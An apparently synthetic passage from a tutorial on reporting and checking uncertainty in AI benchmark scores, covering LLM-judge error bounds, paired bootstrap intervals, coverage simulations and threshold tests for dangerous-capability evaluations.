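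A bound taken from other models, other tasks or an expert's impression is a guess, and collecting more output from the judges does not turn it into a measurement. Ameur and colleagues show that each judge's accuracy can be estimated from three judges' verdicts without human labels, but only if the judges err independently. In one of their examples, assuming independence gave a pass rate of 50.2% when the truth was 52.5%. Allowing for dependence widened the estimate to a range of 41.3% to 59.7%, but the size of that allowance had to come from outside the judges' data. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) likewise relies on external calibration for its bounds on r and s. A measured bound on one kind of bias can also leave out others. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) limits the effect of bias patterns that an evaluator can measure, but makes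 no claim about whether the judge's scores are accurate.

An evaluator who can only guess the size of an error can work out how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. In the comparison of A and B, suppose the grader rejects 90% of both models' wrong answers and accepts 93% of B's right ones. A's lead disappears if the grader accepts 98.7% of A's right answers. Readers can then judge whether a gap of almost 6 points between the two acceptance rates is plausible, and the evaluator can test for it with a small audit. When there is no external evidence on how the errors of a panel of judges depend on each other, Ameur and colleagues recommend showing how the result changes with the assumed dependence and not declaring a winner.

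## Reporting a combined score and checking its error bar

A combined score often becomes the input to another calculation. A reader may want to change an index's weights or subtract one model's index score from another's, and a single ± is not enough for either.

### What to publish

| Publish | So that a reader can |
|---|---|
| The score for every model, question and attempt | Recalculate the result with other weights, formulas or models |
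| A label for each question and its group | Compare models question by question and allow for similar questions |
| The numbers of questions, groups and attempts | Check whether the stated error is plausible |
| The type of interval and the sources of variation it covers | Convert it before combining it with other errors |
| The assumed dependence between errors | See which errors might cancel or add up |
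| The covariance matrix or bootstrap draws | Combine the scores even if the question-level results are secret |

The question-level scores matter most because most of the other items can be derived from them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should release them by default, along with the questions, test conditions and responses. The paper's repository, OpenEval, has more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Error calculations need a label for each question and its group but not the question's text, so evaluators concerned that published questions can leak into training data can release the scores without the text.

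*Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a common format for recording who ran a test, with which settings, and how they calculated the score. Question-level results are optional. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, also includes questions about how uncertainty enters comparisons between models and how readers will learn of later corrections.

Stating the assumed dependence can take one sentence. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) reports intervals for eight image-recognition tasks and notes that the tasks use separate sets of images. A reader therefore knows that resampling each task independently gives a valid interval for the average.

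A covariance matrix is enough to calculate error bars for averages and differences. It has 45 distinct entries for nine scores, and 171 for two models on nine benchmarks. Other formulas need the draws themselves, and every model's draws must come from the same resampled questions. *VLA-Retain* (2026), a benchmark for robot-control models, measures the worst side effect of extra training across several abilities. In each draw, it resamples 40 families of tasks, applies the same resample to the model before and after training, and finds the worst change again. A reader could not get the interval for the worst change from the separate intervals for each ability, because the worst-affected ability can differ between draws.

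### The Beam report as a model

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company compared versions of Beam, its first open-weight model, during development:

1. Rescale each benchmark score s to z = (s − f)/(h − f). Here f is the score of a model that Beam should at least match, and h is the score of a stronger model that serves as the target.
2. Average the rescaled scores within each category, such as safety, and then average the categories.
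3. Resample the tasks 10,000 times, keeping both models' results and all repeated attempts at a task together, and repeat the first two steps each time.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the difference between the two models.

This procedure is good because it keeps the models paired throughout the calculation. Reflection AI also says that the intervals leave out variation between training runs, systematic grading errors and uncertainty in the reference scores f and h.

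Uncertainty in the reference scores can reverse the overall order of two versions. Suppose f is 50 and h is 70, and the two versions score 62 and 58. The lead is 0.20 on the new scale. If the gap between the references is 20 ± 4, the lead is between 0.17 and 0.25. This can't reverse the order on that benchmark, but it changes the benchmark's weight in the combined score.

A reader can copy this method but can't repeat the calculation, because the description omits the benchmarks, the reference scores, and whether the program resamples each benchmark separately. It also doesn't mention grouping similar tasks.

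The report's main capability tables give only scores, without intervals or numbers of attempts, but a reader can sometimes work out how many tasks a model solved. For example, all four published scores on a benchmark of 51 hard software tasks correspond to whole numbers of tasks. Beam's 76.5% is 39 tasks and Kimi K3's 88.2% is 45. If each model made one attempt per task, Beam's Wilson interval runs from 63% to 86%.

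The table doesn't show which tasks each model solved, and without that we can't tell whether Kimi K3's lead of six tasks is more than noise. If Beam solved none of the tasks that Kimi K3 failed, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.03. If Beam solved one of them, the p-value is 0.07. Publishing each model's pass or fail result on all 51 tasks would settle the question.

### Testing coverage by simulation

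Nobody knows the true score on a real benchmark, so evaluators have to test their intervals on simulated data:

1. **Copy the design.** Use the same numbers of benchmarks, groups, questions and attempts as the real test.
2. **Set the truth.** Give each model an ability a. Its true score is its average chance of success over a very large number of simulated questions, such as a million.
3. **Draw the questions.** Give each group a difficulty g and each question an extra difficulty q. The chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(−(a − g − q))). All models face the same g and q, which makes their scores correlated.
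4. **Draw the shared errors.** If one grader marks several benchmarks, draw its error once and apply it to all of them.
5. **Run the full calculation.** Draw the answers and calculate the interval exactly as for the real result, including any rescaling or choice of the best setting.
6. **Count.** Repeat steps 3 to 5 about 2,000 times and count how many intervals contain the true score.

With 2,000 repetitions, a coverage estimate near 95% has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05/2,000), or about 0.5 percentage points, so a result of 94% could still be due to chance.

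It helps to know roughly what the program should find. Suppose an index averages four benchmarks, each with 300 questions in groups of ten. Scores are near 50%, and two questions in the same group have a correlation of 0.3. One judge grades everything and shifts all four scores equally, with a standard deviation of 2 points across possible judges. If the errors are normal, the coverage should be:

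| Method | 95% half-width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all questions as independent, ignore the judge | ±2.8 | 59% |
| Allow for groups, ignore the judge | ±5.4 | 89% |
| Allow for groups and the judge | ±6.7 | 95% |
| Interval arithmetic, allowing for groups but ignoring the judge | ±10.9 | 99.9% |

Interval arithmetic covers the judge's error here only because its interval is wider than the other errors require. If the judge's shifts had a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval's coverage would be about 71%. The judge's shift would cancel in the difference between two models' scores, so that difference needs its own test.

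D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ran such a test for agents that operate phone apps. They simulated 15 apps with eight scenarios each, such as sending an email. Each scenario had 27 configurations, which differed in details such as the app's data, and the agent attempted each configuration three times. They took the apps' success rates and the amount of variation from real evaluations, and simulated 200 experiments with 500 bootstrap resamples each.

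| What the bootstrap resamples | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Attempts | 17% |
| Attempts and configurations | 56% |
| Attempts, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

For an unbiased estimate with normal errors, 17% coverage means the interval is about nine times too narrow. The simulated benchmark has 9,720 attempts but only 120 scenarios, which differ greatly in difficulty. D'Oro and colleagues never resample the apps, so the 95% figure applies to new scenarios in these 15 apps, not to other apps.

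Resampling at every level can also make an interval too wide. Engineers at Indeed, the job-search company, simulated a model that labels 200 inputs five times each. Coverage was 95.2% when they resampled inputs and kept each input's five answers together. Also resampling the answers to each input raised coverage to 98.9% and made the intervals 31% wider, because the extra step counts the randomness of the answers almost twice. This mattered in Indeed's simulation because nearly all the variation was between answers to the same input. It made little difference in the phone simulation, where most of the variation was between scenarios.

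Indeed also tried replacing the five answers with their most common label. Coverage fell to 0% because a majority vote has a different accuracy from a single answer, so the interval was around the wrong quantity and correcting its width would not have fixed it. For example, with two possible labels, if a single answer is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time.

A coverage test takes little compute because it needs no answers from real models. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) ran one with its own group sizes, such as 110 cases from 56 problems, and warns that its intervals may be too narrow for rates below about 10%. Evaluators should therefore test several true scores, including some near 0% and 100%.

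### What the software assumes

Besides Wolfram's functions for worst-case ranges and standard errors, there is INTLAB, a library for MATLAB and GNU Octave that offers interval and affine arithmetic. A user can find out what a program assumes by entering x = 70 ± 4 and then subtracting x from itself and adding it to itself:

| Type of software | x − x | x + x |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 ± 8 | 140 ± 8 |
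| Standard errors, treated as independent | 0 ± 5.7 | 140 ± 5.7 |
| Tracks the source of each error | 0 | 140 ± 8 |

Only the last row is right in both columns. Interval software allows every combination of values, so any error makes the result too wide. Software that treats standard errors as independent can make the result too wide or too narrow, and the output doesn't show when it is too narrow. Users who know the correlations have to enter them. Wolfram provides VectorAround for correlated numbers and AroundReplace to substitute uncertain values into a formula while accounting for correlations.

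Interval software also accepts a standard error as a half-width without warning, although its guarantee then no longer holds.

A third kind of software, such as Bowyer and colleagues' Python library bayes_evals, draws complete sets of plausible values and recalculates the formula for each set. For F1, they draw the shares of true alarms, false alarms, missed cases and correct rejections together, because precision and recall both depend on the number of true alarms. In their simulations, the resulting intervals contained the true value about as often as stated, while bootstrap intervals contained it less often than stated. The method assumes that all combinations of the four shares were equally likely before the test.

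### Checking someone else's error bar

These signs don't require access to the data:

| Sign | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The error would need a larger test than the one used | The evaluator counted repeated answers or similar questions as independent, or included only run-to-run variation |
| An index's error is smaller than one component's error times its weight | The index's error leaves out a source of variation |
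| The interval extends below 0 or above 100% | The evaluator used the usual formula on a small test, or interval arithmetic with a repeated quantity |
| A score of 0 or 100% has zero error | The evaluator used the usual formula or an ordinary bootstrap |
| The error of a lead is the root-sum-of-squares of two scores from the same questions | The evaluator ignored the pairing |
| Only one of two compared scores has an error | The evaluator treated the other as exact |
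| The score is the best of many settings tried on the same questions | The evaluator ignored the effect of choosing the best |

For the first check, a score s with a 95% half-width h implies a test of about s(1 − s) × (1.96/h)² independent questions. A result of 80 ± 3 percent implies 683. If the test has only 30 problems, the error bar almost certainly leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of problems. Partial credit and repeated attempts reduce the true error, so a small mismatch doesn't prove that the error bar is wrong.

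Intervals that extend past 100% are common on small tests. Bowyer and colleagues give a condition for when this happens, which implies that on a 20-question test the usual 95% interval extends past 100% for any score of about 84% or more, except 100% itself.

*Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* notes that a rival method's average of 88.47 lies outside the intervals for its own method's average, but also that it has no interval for the rival's. Image-by-image results for both methods would give a proper interval for the difference between their averages.

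Reporting the score of the best setting can overstate performance by several points. If 20 settings are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the best score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it will be about 2.6 points too high. The simplest remedy is to choose the setting on some of the questions and report its score on the others. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) addresses this problem with an estimate based on repeated splits of the questions. In its simulations, the coverage of its intervals was within 0.6 percentage points of the stated level on tests of at least 500 questions.

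### Comparing an interval with a threshold

Some decisions depend on whether a score is above or below a fixed threshold. For example, a developer might have to show that a model succeeds at fewer than 20% of the tasks in a dangerous field. The upper end of the interval then has to be below 20%, not just the score itself. To show that a model exceeds a threshold, the lower end has to be above it. If the threshold lies inside the interval, the result is inconclusive, and the decision rule should state in advance what happens in that case. When missing a dangerous capability would be worse than a false alarm, it makes sense to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

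Only one end of the interval matters for each claim, so a 5% test uses 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96. Suppose the model succeeds at 8 of 60 tasks, or 13.3%. The one-sided 95% Wilson upper bound is 22.2%, so the developer has not shown that the rate is below the 20% limit. With 16 successes in 120 tasks, the score is the same but the bound is 19.3%, which is below the limit. An evaluator can work out the pass mark before testing. With 60 tasks, the model passes if it succeeds at no more than six.

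Any systematic error has to be added to the bound. If better prompting might raise the success rate by up to 5 points, the bound of 19.3% becomes 24.3%, and the model no longer passes.

Only some claims need a correction for the number of tests. To claim that a model is below the threshold on all of five tests, the developer needs all five upper bounds to be below it, but doesn't need a correction. If the claim is false, the model is at or above the threshold on at least one test, and that test's upper bound has at most a 5% chance of falling below the threshold.

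Retesting until a version passes makes a pass by chance more likely. If a developer tests ten versions on fresh tasks, each at the 5% level, and all of them are exactly at the threshold, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Testing each version at the 0.5% level keeps that chance below 5%.
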